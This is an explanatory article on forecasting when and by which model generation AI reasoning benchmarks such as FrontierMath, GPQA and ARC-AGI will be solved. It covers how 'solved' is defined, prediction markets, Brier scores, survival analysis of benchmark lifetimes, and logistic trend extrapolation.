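# Forecasting which AI model generation will first solve a reasoning benchmark

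## What these forecasts ask

Forecasting which AI model generation will first solve a reasoning benchmark means predicting which group of models sold under one name, such as OpenAI's GPT-5, will first reach a stated score on a fixed test. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. Reasoning benchmarks concentrate on problems in mathematics, science or unfamiliar puzzles that take several dependent steps and can't be solved just by recalling a fact. Most of the systems tested are large language models, which are programs that learn from huge quantities of text and respond in text. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and forecasters try to predict those scores beforehand.

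### How a reasoning benchmark works

FrontierMath, a mathematics test from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a typical case. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes hundreds of unpublished problems, written by more than 60 mathematicians, that typically take a specialist hours or days. Each answer is an exact integer or a mathematical object such as a matrix, so a short program can check a model's answer against the stored one. The answers are large or complicated enough that a guess is right less than 1% of the time. The score is the percentage of problems answered correctly. At the launch in November 2024, none of six leading models scored above 2%.

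Other tests use different scoring, so the same percentage can mean different things on each. GPQA consists of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, designed to be hard to answer by searching the web. Random guessing scores 25%, according to the GPQA abstract that Belshaw quotes on a personal blog. GPT-4 scored 39% in the original study, only 14 points above chance, whereas guessing would contribute almost nothing to a 39% score on FrontierMath. ARC-AGI-3, from the ARC Prize Foundation, uses small turn-based games instead of a list of questions. It gives the system no instructions and measures how few actions the system needs to work out the goal and reach it.

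### What "solved" means

Most forecasting questions set a threshold, the score at which the benchmark counts as solved. The simplest threshold is a fixed percentage, such as 85% on FrontierMath. Anyone can check whether a model has reached it, though the choice of percentage is subjective.

A human baseline is more meaningful but harder to pin down. On GPQA, experts in the relevant field scored 65%, or 74% after discounting their clear mistakes, and skilled non-experts with full web access scored 34%. Traders on Manifold, a play-money betting site, argued over which expert figure a model had to beat. The comments under *Will a LLM beat human experts on GPQA by Jan 1, 2025?* mention 69.7%, 74% and 81.3%, which differ partly because the experts had done different subsets of the questions. The ARC-AGI-3 baseline comes from about 500 members of the public. As ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra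 on ARC-AGI-3* explains, it is the median number of actions among the players who completed a level. That median excludes people who gave up, so it describes a successful player rather than a typical one. FrontierMath had no human percentage when forecasters began predicting its scores, only the opinion of three Fields medallists and an olympiad coach that the problems were exceptionally hard.

The strictest meaning of "solved" is reaching the score ceiling, the highest score a correct solver could get. This ceiling is below 100% when some stored answers are wrong. Besiroglu and colleagues had a random sample of FrontierMath problems reviewed a second time, and about 1 in 20 needed correction. If all of those errors were in the stored answers and nobody fixed them, a perfect mathematician would score about 95%, and a question with a threshold of 97% could never resolve Yes.

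A benchmark is saturated when the top scores are so close to the maximum that it no longer separates the best models. GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, is now saturated. In the comparison accompanying OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September 2026, six models from three developers score between 92.6% and 96.0%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level questions from many subjects, GPT-6 Astra scores 57.2% in the same comparison and Anthropic's older Claude Fable 5.1 scores 65.0%, so a new generation does not necessarily take the lead.

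### Models, systems and generations

A model is the trained program. A system is the model together with its tools, prompts, repeated attempts and other software, and benchmark scores always belong to a system. The same model can score very differently in different systems. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 in two harnesses, a harness being the software that passes the game to the model and the model's moves back. In the standard harness, where the model carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, its best score was 62.7%. In a harness that also preserved the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations, its best score was 99.9%. Whether a forecast that Astra would pass 85% was right therefore depends on the harness. Forecasters use the word elicitation for the effort that goes into getting the best performance out of a given model. Even a small amount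 can raise scores a lot. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) describes an example with the earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol.

A model generation is the group of models that a developer releases under one headline name or number. A point release is a model that comes out between headline numbers. On Epoch AI's combined capability index, GPT-5.2 Pro (December 2025), GPT-5.3 Codex (February 2026), GPT-5.4 Pro (March) and GPT-5.5 Pro (April) were each the best reasoning model when they came out. All four belong to the GPT-5 generation, which kept improving throughout. "GPT-5 will score X" is therefore an incomplete prediction until someone specifies which GPT-5 model it refers to. Under the rules of one market on GPT-5's release date, preserved in Struct's *Will GPT-5 be released on August 5?*, a product called ChatGPT-5o would count as GPT-5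 but GPT-4.5 would not.

### Where the forecasts come from

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if an event happens. Struct's *GPT-5 scores above 40% on Humanity's Last Exam* records one such market, which had 292 traders. In the last listed trades, a Yes share cost 0.1 cents and a No share 99.9 cents. Since the winning share pays a dollar, the traders put the probability of Yes at about 0.1%. Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything?* reports that markets with more bettors work better in both theory and practice, which is a reason to be wary of small ones.

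Users of a forecasting platform enter probabilities instead of trading, and the site combines these forecasts and records each user's accuracy. Metaculus, the best known of these platforms, has collected more than 3.2 million predictions on 22,000 questions over 12 years, according to its *Measuring the forecasting accuracy of AI*.

An expert panel puts the same questions to a chosen group. The Forecasting Research Institute runs one called LEAP, the basis for its *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. Every month it surveys scientists, economists, policy specialists, people from industry and superforecasters, who have top records in earlier forecasting tournaments. Open surveys accept anyone who wants to respond. AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, ran one on 2025 and got 421 respondents, mainly through X and its own newsletter. Epoch AI's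 *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes them as fairly junior, and half of them expected machines to outdo humans at every task by 2030, so their combined forecast doesn't represent what AI researchers think.

### Three ways to put the question

In a threshold question, forecasters estimate the probability that an AI model will reach a given score by a deadline. Metaculus' *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?* drew 293 forecasters and resolved No. A model from any company would have counted, whatever its name.

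A best-score question asks forecasters to predict the highest score reached by a fixed date. The AI Digest survey, for example, asked "What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?" *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Midway through that period, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best reported score from 2% to roughly 24%, so late respondents knew of a much higher score than early ones did. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* explains that the survey's headline figure is the median of respondents' individual medians. For FrontierMath it was 40%, close to the eventual result.

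A forecast of the best score on a benchmark also implies how likely that score is to reach a given threshold. The 15 people who answered Metaculus' *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025?* (2024) had a median forecast of about 66% and gave a one-in-four chance to a score above 78%, so they must have given a score of 85% or more less than a one-in-four chance. If a market uses score ranges, readers can add the probabilities of the ranges above the threshold. Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, which covers the hardest part of the test at the end of 2026, at one point gave a 9% chance to a score of 80 to 90 and a 4% chance to 90 or above, for a 13% chance of reaching 80.

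A named-model question ties the outcome to a particular product. In May 2024, Metaculus opened *Will AI capabilities plateau with the next generation* (2024), with a separate line for each of three models that did not yet exist. The community gave 3% for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 8.5% each for Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2 Ultra. Although it asked about a plateau in capabilities rather than a test score, it used the common format of separate yes-or-no questions, any number of which could resolve Yes. By contrast, "Which model will be first?" can have only one right answer, so the probabilities must add up to 100%, including some for an unlisted model and some for no model at all.

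Manifold's *Will OpenAI's next major LLM (after GPT-4) surpass 74% accuracy* applies this format to a real benchmark, GPQA, with the threshold set at its adjusted expert score. The question's author could not know what OpenAI would call its next large language model (LLM), so a model could qualify in any of three ways: OpenAI staff consistently called it GPT-4.5 or GPT-5, a credible source estimated that its training took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, or more than 70% of the author's Twitter followers regarded it as the successor to GPT-4. The market resolved Yes. It would have done so even if a rival company's model had passed 74% a year earlier, because the question was whether OpenAI's model would pass, not whether it would pass first.

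### Dates as distributions, and how to score a forecast

A forecaster answers a question about timing with a probability distribution over possible dates. The event is as likely to come before the median date as after it. Platforms usually add the interval from the lower quartile to the upper, which holds the middle 50% of the probability. In Metaculus' *When will OpenAI announce GPT-5?* (2023), the final community median was 14 August 2025, with an interval from 30 July to 12 September and a 2.4% probability of a date after 15 May 2026. OpenAI announced the model on 7 August.

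Around the start of November 2025, a panel beside Metaculus' *Will OpenAI announce a GPT-5 AI model in 2025?* (2025) showed forecasts from 16 people for the release of GPT-6. Their median date was 9 March 2027, with a 50% interval that began on 26 September 2026. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra debuted on 3 September 2026, six months before the median and about three weeks before the interval began. The forecasters had given a release that early less than a one-in-four chance. This is only mild evidence against them, because a 50% interval should miss half the time.

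For yes-or-no questions the usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared distance between the forecast and what happened:

$$B = (p - o)^2$$

Here *p* is the stated probability, and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A score of 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. The forecast for the FrontierMath threshold question was 14% around the start of November 2025. The question resolved No, so that forecast scores 0.14², or about 0.02. If a model had reached 85% in time, the same forecast would have scored 0.86², or about 0.74. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever the outcome.

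Suppose the event's true chance is *q*. The expected Brier score then works out as

$$E[B] = (p - q)^2 + q(1 - q)$$

The second term is luck, which no forecaster can remove. The first is zero only when *p* equals *q*, so the best strategy is to state the probability one believes. A single question is also a weak test of skill. If the true chance is 70%, answering 60% worsens the average score by only 0.01, while the correct answer of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Comparisons between forecasters therefore need many questions. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (Lu, 2025) used 464 from Metaculus.

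### Four estimates in one

Take the claim that GPT-7 will be the first model to pass 90% on some test before 2028. For it to come out true, four things have to happen. Some developer must have a model capable of 90% in time (*C*). OpenAI must be the first to release one (*R*). That model must carry the name GPT-7 and not, say, GPT-6.4 (*N*). And whoever judges the question must accept the score under its written criteria (*J*). The probability of the whole is a product:

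$$P(\text{Yes}) = P(C) \times P(R \mid C) \times P(N \mid C, R) \times P(J \mid C, R, N)$$

The vertical bar means "given that". Each factor assumes that the earlier ones have come true, which matters because they are not independent. For example, a delay at OpenAI gives rivals more time to solve the benchmark first. A forecaster who puts each of the four at 80% should put the claim at about 41%.

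Each factor has a recent example. Capability can jump quickly. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% on ARC-AGI-3, and within months Astra scored at least 62.7%. Release depends on more than capability. Axios reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's launch to add safety tests after finding that its hacking skills might be dangerous. The generation number may not change with each record, since OpenAI released four record-setting models in under five months without moving past 5. A judge may also decline to give an answer. Metaculus annulled the FrontierMath Tier 4 part of *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, a 2026 question with 143 forecasters, closing that part without an answer and scoring nobody's forecast on it.

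## How long earlier benchmarks lasted before they were solved

*P(C)*, the chance that some developer has a capable enough model in time, is the easiest of the four factors to estimate from past cases. A forecaster can set aside the details of a particular test and calculate a base rate, meaning how often or how quickly similar tests were solved. This requires a start date and an end date for each benchmark, and a rule for benchmarks that nobody has solved yet.

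### Why saturation is a poor end date

The most thorough recent study of ageing benchmarks measures saturation. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 text-only benchmarks and 14 properties that might affect how quickly each one wears out, such as its age, its size and who wrote the questions. They make saturation measurable by requiring the top models to be statistically indistinguishable as well as close to the ceiling. To check for this, they take the gap between the best score and the fifth best, and divide it by the standard error of that gap, which is the difference that chance alone would typically produce:

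$$R = \frac{s_1 - s_5}{SE}, \qquad \text{index} = e^{-R^2}$$

An index near 1 means that the gap is lost in the noise. Anything from 0.7 upwards counts as high saturation.

On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition mathematics problems, OpenAI's o3 led with 99.2% and the fifth-ranked model scored 98.2%. The standard error is 3.4 points, so *R* is about 0.30 and the saturation index is 0.92. The standard error is large for 500 questions because Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of each benchmark's question count, so that huge benchmarks don't dominate. MATH-500 counts as about 22 questions. With all 500 counted, the same scores would give an index of 0.14, which is low on their scale. When they counted every question in all the benchmarks, the ranking of benchmarks hardly changed, but only 18% of them stayed in the same saturation band, out of five.

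Their main result, that 29 of the 60 benchmarks show high saturation, is therefore uncertain. The effect of age is also uncertain, since the saturated share is 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those older than five years, a difference that is not statistically significant. These figures also come from a single snapshot of benchmarks still in use, so they don't show how many benchmarks of a given age became saturated in the following year.

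Benchmarks written by experts were less saturated than others of comparable age, but the comparison is rough because the kinds of benchmark differed so much in age. Keeping the test questions private made no detectable difference to saturation. Only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, too few to rule out a sizeable effect, but forecasters have little reason to add years to an estimate just because a benchmark's questions are private.

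The larger difficulty is that a saturated benchmark may not be solved. Akhtar and colleagues use the best score so far as a stand-in for the ceiling, so the leading models always look close to it. LiveBench, a regularly updated test, has an index of 0.99 although its leaders score only about 79%. Conversely, they class ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles on coloured grids, as unsaturated, although a model had passed 85% on its first version in 2024. A forecast of when a model will reach a fixed score therefore needs data on how long earlier benchmarks took to reach a fixed score, rather than how long they took to saturate.

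### What the older record shows

In *Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence*, Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues (2022) tracked scores over time using results for 3,765 language and computer vision benchmarks from Papers With Code, then the largest public collection of such results. Only about half of the benchmarks had results from three or more different times. A clustering program grouped 1,079 score histories from benchmarks with longer records by shape. It put 460 in a group that rose steadily, 378 in one that rose early and then flattened, and 241 in one that stayed flat before a sudden jump.

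The last group shows that a benchmark may still be solved soon after scores stop rising. Progress on the easier part of FrontierMath, Tiers 1–3, seemed to have stalled around the time of GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reports that GPT-5 solved 29% of the problems in one attempt and 46% at least once in 32 attempts. Going from 16 to 32 attempts added only 1.5 percentage points. Later models passed 85% in June 2026, on a version with many errors corrected.

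Ott and colleagues also checked how complete their source, Papers With Code, was. They sampled 365 of the papers that cited 20 benchmarks and estimated that about 291 papers had set a new record on one of those benchmarks. Papers With Code included 95 of these, or roughly a third. Missing records can only make the first recorded pass later than the true one, so lifetimes taken from a public leaderboard tend to be too long. A benchmark that nobody tests anymore also looks the same on a leaderboard as one that no model can solve.

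### Ten benchmarks and their first solvers

The table covers ten reasoning benchmarks and treats each as solved once a model scores 85%. This threshold is arbitrary, but ARC Prize used it for its grand prize and Metaculus for its FrontierMath question. A score counts even if the developer had not yet released the model. Lifetimes are in completed months, except for FrontierMath Erdős, whose eight weeks are rounded up to two months. A plus sign marks a benchmark that was still unsolved at the last check.

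| Benchmark | Published | First reached 85% | First system to reach it | Months unsolved | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Nov 2019 | Dec 2024 | o3 preview, high-compute setting (OpenAI) | 61 | Solved; two successors published |
| MMLU | Sep 2020 | Mar 2023 | GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 30 | Solved; harder version published |
| MATH | Mar 2021 | Sep 2024 | o1-preview and o1 (OpenAI), same day | 42 | Saturated; top five at 98–99% in 2025 |
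| GPQA Diamond | Nov 2023 | Dec 2024 | o3 preview (OpenAI) | 13 | Saturated; leaders at 93–96% |
| FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | Nov 2024 | Jun 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro (OpenAI) and Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic), level | 19 | Solved; about 87% in June |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Jan 2025 | Not by Sep 2026 | None | 19+ | 65.0% in September |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Mar 2025 | Dec 2026 | Four competition teams, led by Fields Model | 20 | Solved; best entry 91.25% |
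| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Jul 2025 | Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 11 | Saturated; 98% in September |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Mar 2026 | Sep 2026 | GPT-6 Astra in the provider's harness (OpenAI) | 5 | 100% in the same kind of harness |
| FrontierMath Erdős | Sep 2026 | Not by 29 Oct 2026 | None | 2+ | 17 of 68 problems solved by anyone |

OpenAI reported 86.4% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, when it announced GPT-4. On MATH, a collection of school competition problems, it reported 85.5% for o1-preview and 94.8% for o1, both general-purpose models given a single attempt at each problem. Specialised systems that chose among many attempts had passed 85% on MATH a few months earlier.

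The o3 preview scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond and 87.5% on ARC-AGI-1, both announced on 20 December 2024. OpenAI never sold that version of o3. Akhtar and colleagues list late-2025 scores for GPQA Diamond, and only GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 exceed 85%. Grok 4 came out first, in July 2025. If a forecasting question had required a released model and an outside measurement, the winner could have been Grok 4, and GPQA Diamond could have lasted about 20 months instead of 13.

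The FrontierMath dates rest on weaker evidence. Digital Applied (2026), a secondary source, puts Claude Fable 5 at roughly 88% on Tier 4 in June 2026, and both Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 Pro at about 87% on Tiers 1–3. The Tiers 1–3 scores are well within the margin of error of each other, so the first solver there can't be named with confidence. On Tier 4, Fable 5 was first at a threshold of 85%, but at 90% it would have been GPT-6 Astra, for which OpenAI reported 98% in September. The higher threshold would have delayed the solve date by less than three months but changed which company was first.

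*ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams passed 85% on the private test of ARC-AGI-2, where the previous year's winner had scored 24.03%. The winning programs can all run offline, so they don't rely on calling a commercial model over the internet. A commercial model may have reached 85% sooner on another version of the test, in which case 20 months is too long an estimate of how long the benchmark lasted. The estimate for ARC-AGI-3 may be too short, because GPT-6 Astra solved it only with help from the provider's harness, and the best entry in the 2026 competition scored 72.56%.

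### Why unsolved benchmarks have to stay in the sample

Deleting the two unfinished rows and averaging the rest would bias the average lifetime downwards, because the benchmarks still unsolved on any given day tend to be the longer-lasting ones. Suppose researchers publish ten tests on the same day, five of which will last one year and five four years. After two years, a forecaster who looks only at solved tests would conclude that tests last one year on average, when the true average is two and a half.

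In statistics, a benchmark that is still unsolved is a censored case, meaning that only its minimum lifetime is known. Humanity's Last Exam lasted at least 19 months and FrontierMath Erdős at least two. The standard way to use such cases is the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It counts each unsolved benchmark for as long as it was observed, then drops it without assuming that it was solved or that it never will be.

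At every age at which a benchmark fell, the forecaster counts how many were still unsolved and under observation just before (*n*) and how many fell (*d*). The fraction that got through is 1 − *d*/*n*. Multiplying these fractions gives the estimated share *S*(*t*) of benchmarks still unsolved at age *t*:

$$S(t) = \prod_{t_i \le t}\left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

The table starts with ten benchmarks. FrontierMath Erdős is counted only up to two months because observation ends there, so nine remain just before ARC-AGI-3 is solved at five months.

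| Age in months | Benchmark solved | Unsolved just before | Fraction getting through | Share still unsolved, *S* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | ARC-AGI-3 | 9 | 8/9 | 0.889 |
| 11 | FrontierMath Tier 4 | 8 | 7/8 | 0.778 |
| 13 | GPQA Diamond | 7 | 6/7 | 0.667 |
| 19 | FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 | 6 | 5/6 | 0.556 |
| 20 | ARC-AGI-2 | 4 | 3/4 | 0.417 |
| 30 | MMLU | 3 | 2/3 | 0.278 |
| 42 | MATH | 2 | 1/2 | 0.139 |
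| 61 | ARC-AGI-1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The number of benchmarks under observation drops from six to four between months 19 and 20, because FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 was solved and Humanity's Last Exam was censored. The share still unsolved first falls below half at 20 months, which is the estimated median lifetime. A new benchmark has a 22% chance of being solved within one year and a 58% chance of being solved within two.

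For a benchmark that has already survived a year, the forecaster compares the share unsolved at 24 months with the share at 12:

$$P(\text{solved by 24 months} \mid \text{unsolved at 12}) = 1 - \frac{S(24)}{S(12)} = 1 - \frac{0.417}{0.778} \approx 0.46$$

The base rate is therefore 46%. Leaving out the unsolved benchmarks would have given 50%, since six of the eight solved benchmarks survived their first year and three of those six were solved in their second. Including the unsolved benchmarks changes the rate only slightly because just one of them, Humanity's Last Exam, had reached its first anniversary. The change would be much larger in a collection made up mostly of recent benchmarks.

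The 46% depends only on the seven benchmarks that lasted at least a year, so it is unaffected by how quickly ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath Tier 4 were solved or by the dispute over ARC-AGI-3's harness. Most of the uncertain dates also make little difference. The result would be 43% if a commercial model had solved ARC-AGI-2 at 15 months, and 49% if GPQA Diamond were counted as solved by Grok 4 instead of the o3 preview.

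### How far to trust the estimate

Seven benchmarks are very few. Greenwood's formula, the usual error estimate for this method, adds up *d*/(*n*(*n* − *d*)) over the three benchmarks that fell in their second year:

$$SE \approx 0.536 \times \sqrt{\frac{1}{7 \times 6} + \frac{1}{6 \times 5} + \frac{1}{4 \times 3}} \approx 0.20$$

Here 0.536 is the estimated chance of surviving the second year. With a standard error of 20 percentage points, a rough 95% interval for the chance of being solved that year runs from 7% to 86%. The interval is too narrow because the formula treats the benchmarks as independent, while one strong model can solve several at once. The o3 preview solved two of them on the same day, and the two FrontierMath thresholds were reached in the same month.

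The method also assumes that observation stops for reasons unrelated to how close a benchmark is to being solved. That may not hold for Humanity's Last Exam. *Intelligence Benchmarking*, the methodology page of the model-testing firm Artificial Analysis, now lists it as a legacy evaluation, alongside GPQA Diamond and MATH-500. The firm's main index uses a version called HLE-Diamond. If other testers also stop running the original, a model could pass 85% on it without anyone publishing the score.

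Fame affects which benchmarks enter the table. Research effort is spread very unevenly. Ott and colleagues found that, among language datasets with first results in 2018, the most popular 22% appeared in as many papers as all the others combined. Developers work on famous tests and report their scores, so those tests are probably solved sooner than obscure ones of equal difficulty. This matters less for forecasting than for a study of benchmarks in general, because most forecasting questions are also about famous tests.

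There is also a bias in the other direction. Tests that models can pass on the day they appear rarely become well known, so very short lifetimes are underrepresented. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a set of 544 deliberately easy prompts on which the top five models score 96% to 98% in single attempts. The same models average 85.8% when they have to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related prompts. With a threshold of 95%, this benchmark was solved at publication by the first measure but not by the second.

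### Choosing the comparison group

The 46% figure combines benchmarks from two quite different periods. None of the four published before 2024 was solved in its first year, and only GPQA Diamond was solved in its second, a rate of 25%. Of the six published since then, three have passed their first anniversary. FrontierMath Tiers 1–3 and ARC-AGI-2 were solved in their second year, and Humanity's Last Exam won't complete its second year until January 2027. Lifetimes also shortened within the ARC-AGI series, from 61 months to 20 and then 5.

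If the calculation uses only the newer six benchmarks, to account for faster progress, Kaplan–Meier gives a benchmark a 100% chance of being solved in its second year, because ARC-AGI-2 was the only one still under observation at 20 months and it was solved. Three benchmarks are too few to justify a forecast of 100%. Laplace's rule of succession, a simple way to make such results less extreme, adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the count. It gives (2 + 1)/(3 + 2), or 60%, if Humanity's Last Exam is still unsolved in January, and 80% if it isn't. For an ordinary one-year-old benchmark in December 2026, 60% is probably a better starting point than 46%.

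Another way to choose the group is by subject. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Astra set a record of 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index but scored 164 on the software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1 at 167. A software benchmark is therefore a doubtful guide to when a mathematics benchmark will be solved, and an even more doubtful guide to which company will solve it first. But limiting the table to mathematics leaves only two benchmarks with a completed second year, MATH and FrontierMath Tiers 1–3, and one of them was solved in that year. Each restriction makes the cases more alike and the estimate noisier. With a table this small, it makes more sense to start from the wider group and adjust by judgement.

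New benchmarks are also harder because designers write them to defeat the models available at the time. But a low first score is a poor predictor of how long a benchmark will last. GPT-2 scored 6.9% on MATH, which then lasted 42 months. *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025) gives 6.3% as the best early score on FrontierMath Tier 4, which lasted only 11 months.

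Base rates from earlier benchmarks are harder to apply to FrontierMath Erdős, because nobody knew the answers when it appeared. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom) selects 68 conjectures from 652 open ones that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%) at launch. Reaching 85% would take 58, and some of the conjectures may be far harder than anything mathematicians or machines have proved so far.

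Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of its 68 problems as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. That is a quarter of the benchmark in two months, but it isn't a benchmark score, because some of the 17 were solved outside the official rules, which allow one attempt per problem with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time. Published proofs may also enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare models on the rest. A forecaster would then have to ask whether 85% refers to the original 68 problems or to the shrinking set of unsolved ones.

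## Estimating the crossing date from a trend in scores

Once a benchmark has a few dated scores, a forecaster can fit a curve to them and estimate the crossing date, the day on which the best score first reaches the threshold. Unlike a base rate calculated from the lifetimes of earlier benchmarks, this estimate takes into account how well current models are doing. A one-year-old benchmark with a best score of 70% will probably be solved sooner than one of the same age with a best score of 3%, but the base rate gives both the same chance of being solved by a given date.

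### The logistic model

A straight line through the percentages won't do, because it eventually passes 100%. Scores usually follow an S-curve instead. As Epoch AI describes it, a model far too weak for a test scores no better than guessing, a model about as capable as the test is difficult gains points in proportion to its capability, and a model far too strong scores at or near 100%. The logit, ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), turns this S-curve into a straight line:

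$$\text{logit}\left(\frac{s-g}{c-g}\right) = a + bt$$

Here *s* is the best score at time *t* (in years), *g* is the guessing floor, or the score that random answers would earn, and *c* is the score ceiling. The constant *a* sets where the line starts, and *b* is its slope in logits per year. The fraction on the left rescales the score so that guessing counts as 0 and the ceiling as 1. GPT-4's 39% on GPQA, where guessing earns 25%, becomes 14/75, or about 0.19.

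To find the crossing date, the forecaster writes the equation once for the threshold *T* and once for today's score *s*₀, then subtracts. The waiting time is

$$t^* = \frac{1}{b}\,\ln\frac{(T-g)(c-s_0)}{(c-T)(s_0-g)}$$

In a hypothetical example, the best model scores 20% on a benchmark today, and scores have been rising by 2 logits a year. The threshold is 85%, and guessing scores 0%. The estimated crossing date then depends on the ceiling, the highest score a model can reach on the benchmark.

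| Score ceiling | Logits between 20% and 85% | Years until the crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3.12 | 1.56 |
| 95% | 3.46 | 1.73 |
| 87% | 4.96 | 2.48 |

Lowering the ceiling from 100% to 95% delays the estimated crossing by two months. Lowering it to 87%, for example because many answer keys are wrong, delays the crossing by eleven months. A score of 85% under an 87% ceiling is 98% of the available points, and scores rise slowly that close to the ceiling. An error of one percentage point in the ceiling moves the crossing by about two weeks when the ceiling is near 95%, and by about three months when it is near 87%.

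Early scores contain almost no information about the ceiling. Suppose the best score on the invented benchmark was 3.3% a year ago. The rise since then is about 2 logits whether the ceiling is 100% or 87%, so both curves fit the past equally well. But the curve with the 87% ceiling reaches 85% more than ten months later than the other. The forecaster needs other evidence about the ceiling, such as a second review of the stored answers.

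The floor matters most for multiple-choice tests. With four options per question, a best score of 30% is only 5 points above guessing. At 2 logits a year and a ceiling of 100%, going from 30% to 85% takes 2.0 years. Ignoring the floor would give 1.3 years. A score exactly at the floor has a logit of minus infinity. Epoch AI's *Methodology* avoids this by treating anything below 0.1% as 0.1% and anything above 99.9% as 99.9%.

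Lowering the slope delays the crossing more than raising it by the same amount brings it forward. With the 95% ceiling, a slope of 1.5 logits a year instead of 2 delays the crossing by about seven months, while a slope of 2.5 brings it forward by about four. A sensible forecast therefore has a longer tail on the late side.

### Two real benchmarks that test the model

A forecast crossing date can depend heavily on a single data point, as it does for FrontierMath Tiers 1–3. In August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 29%, a forecaster could have drawn a line through that score and one earlier score on a logit scale, assuming a ceiling of 100%. With the 2% from the benchmark's launch in November 2024 as the earlier score, the slope is about 4 logits a year and the line reaches 85% in April 2026. With the roughly 24% that OpenAI reported for o3 in December 2024, the slope is about 0.4 logits a year and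 the line reaches 85% in early 2032. The actual crossing came in June 2026.

The o3 score gives a bad forecast, probably because the two results came from different set-ups. OpenAI reported the 24% itself, and the 29% comes from single attempts in Epoch AI's own runs. If OpenAI put more effort into elicitation than Epoch AI did, the next model's improvement would look smaller than it was. A forecaster should fit the line to scores that one tester obtained with the same set-up, even if that means leaving out the record score.

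ARC-AGI-3 is harder to forecast. Scores rose from GPT-5.5's 0.43% to GPT-6 Astra's 62.7% in under five months. That is a gain of 6 logits, or about 16 a year, eight times the rate in the invented example. No line through the earlier scores would have predicted this jump. The logistic model assumes the same gain in logits each year, but on some tests scores barely rise until models acquire one missing skill, which then brings nearly all of the gain.

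### Extrapolating over compute

Many early forecasts plotted scores against training compute instead of time. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, and researchers had found that models improve in a regular way as it grows. The equation stays the same except that the logarithm of compute replaces *t*. To get a date, the forecaster must also predict when somebody will train a model with the required amount of compute.

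Lukas Finnveden tried this in December 2020 with the published results of GPT-3, which OpenAI had trained in eight sizes. Finnveden rescaled each category of benchmark so that 0 meant guessing and 1 meant an estimated maximum, then plotted the scores against each model's error at predicting the next piece of text. Published formulas called scaling laws relate that error to compute. Most categories improved smoothly and at similar rates, but arithmetic and unscrambling words stayed flat through the smaller models and then rose sharply. Finnveden concluded that near-perfect scores would take at least 1,000 times more compute than GPT-3, and more likely 100,000 or 1 million times more.

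Finnveden added Google's PaLM to the graphs in 2022, and PaLM 2 and GPT-4 in 2023. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 benchmarks. GPT-4's average score on those four was right on the trend, but it beat the forecast on school science questions and fell short on two tests of language understanding. The 2023 update also switched to a newer scaling law, Chinchilla, which described how to train a better model with the same compute. This switch moved the predicted dates earlier even without the new scores.

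The same graphs show how much a higher threshold can delay the crossing date. In 2023 Finnveden estimated that an average score of 90% would require about one more order of magnitude of compute, and 95% about three. Large training runs had been doubling in size roughly every nine months, according to an estimate cited by Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025). At that rate, each order of magnitude takes about two and a half years, so going from 90% to 95% would have taken about five years if training methods had not improved.

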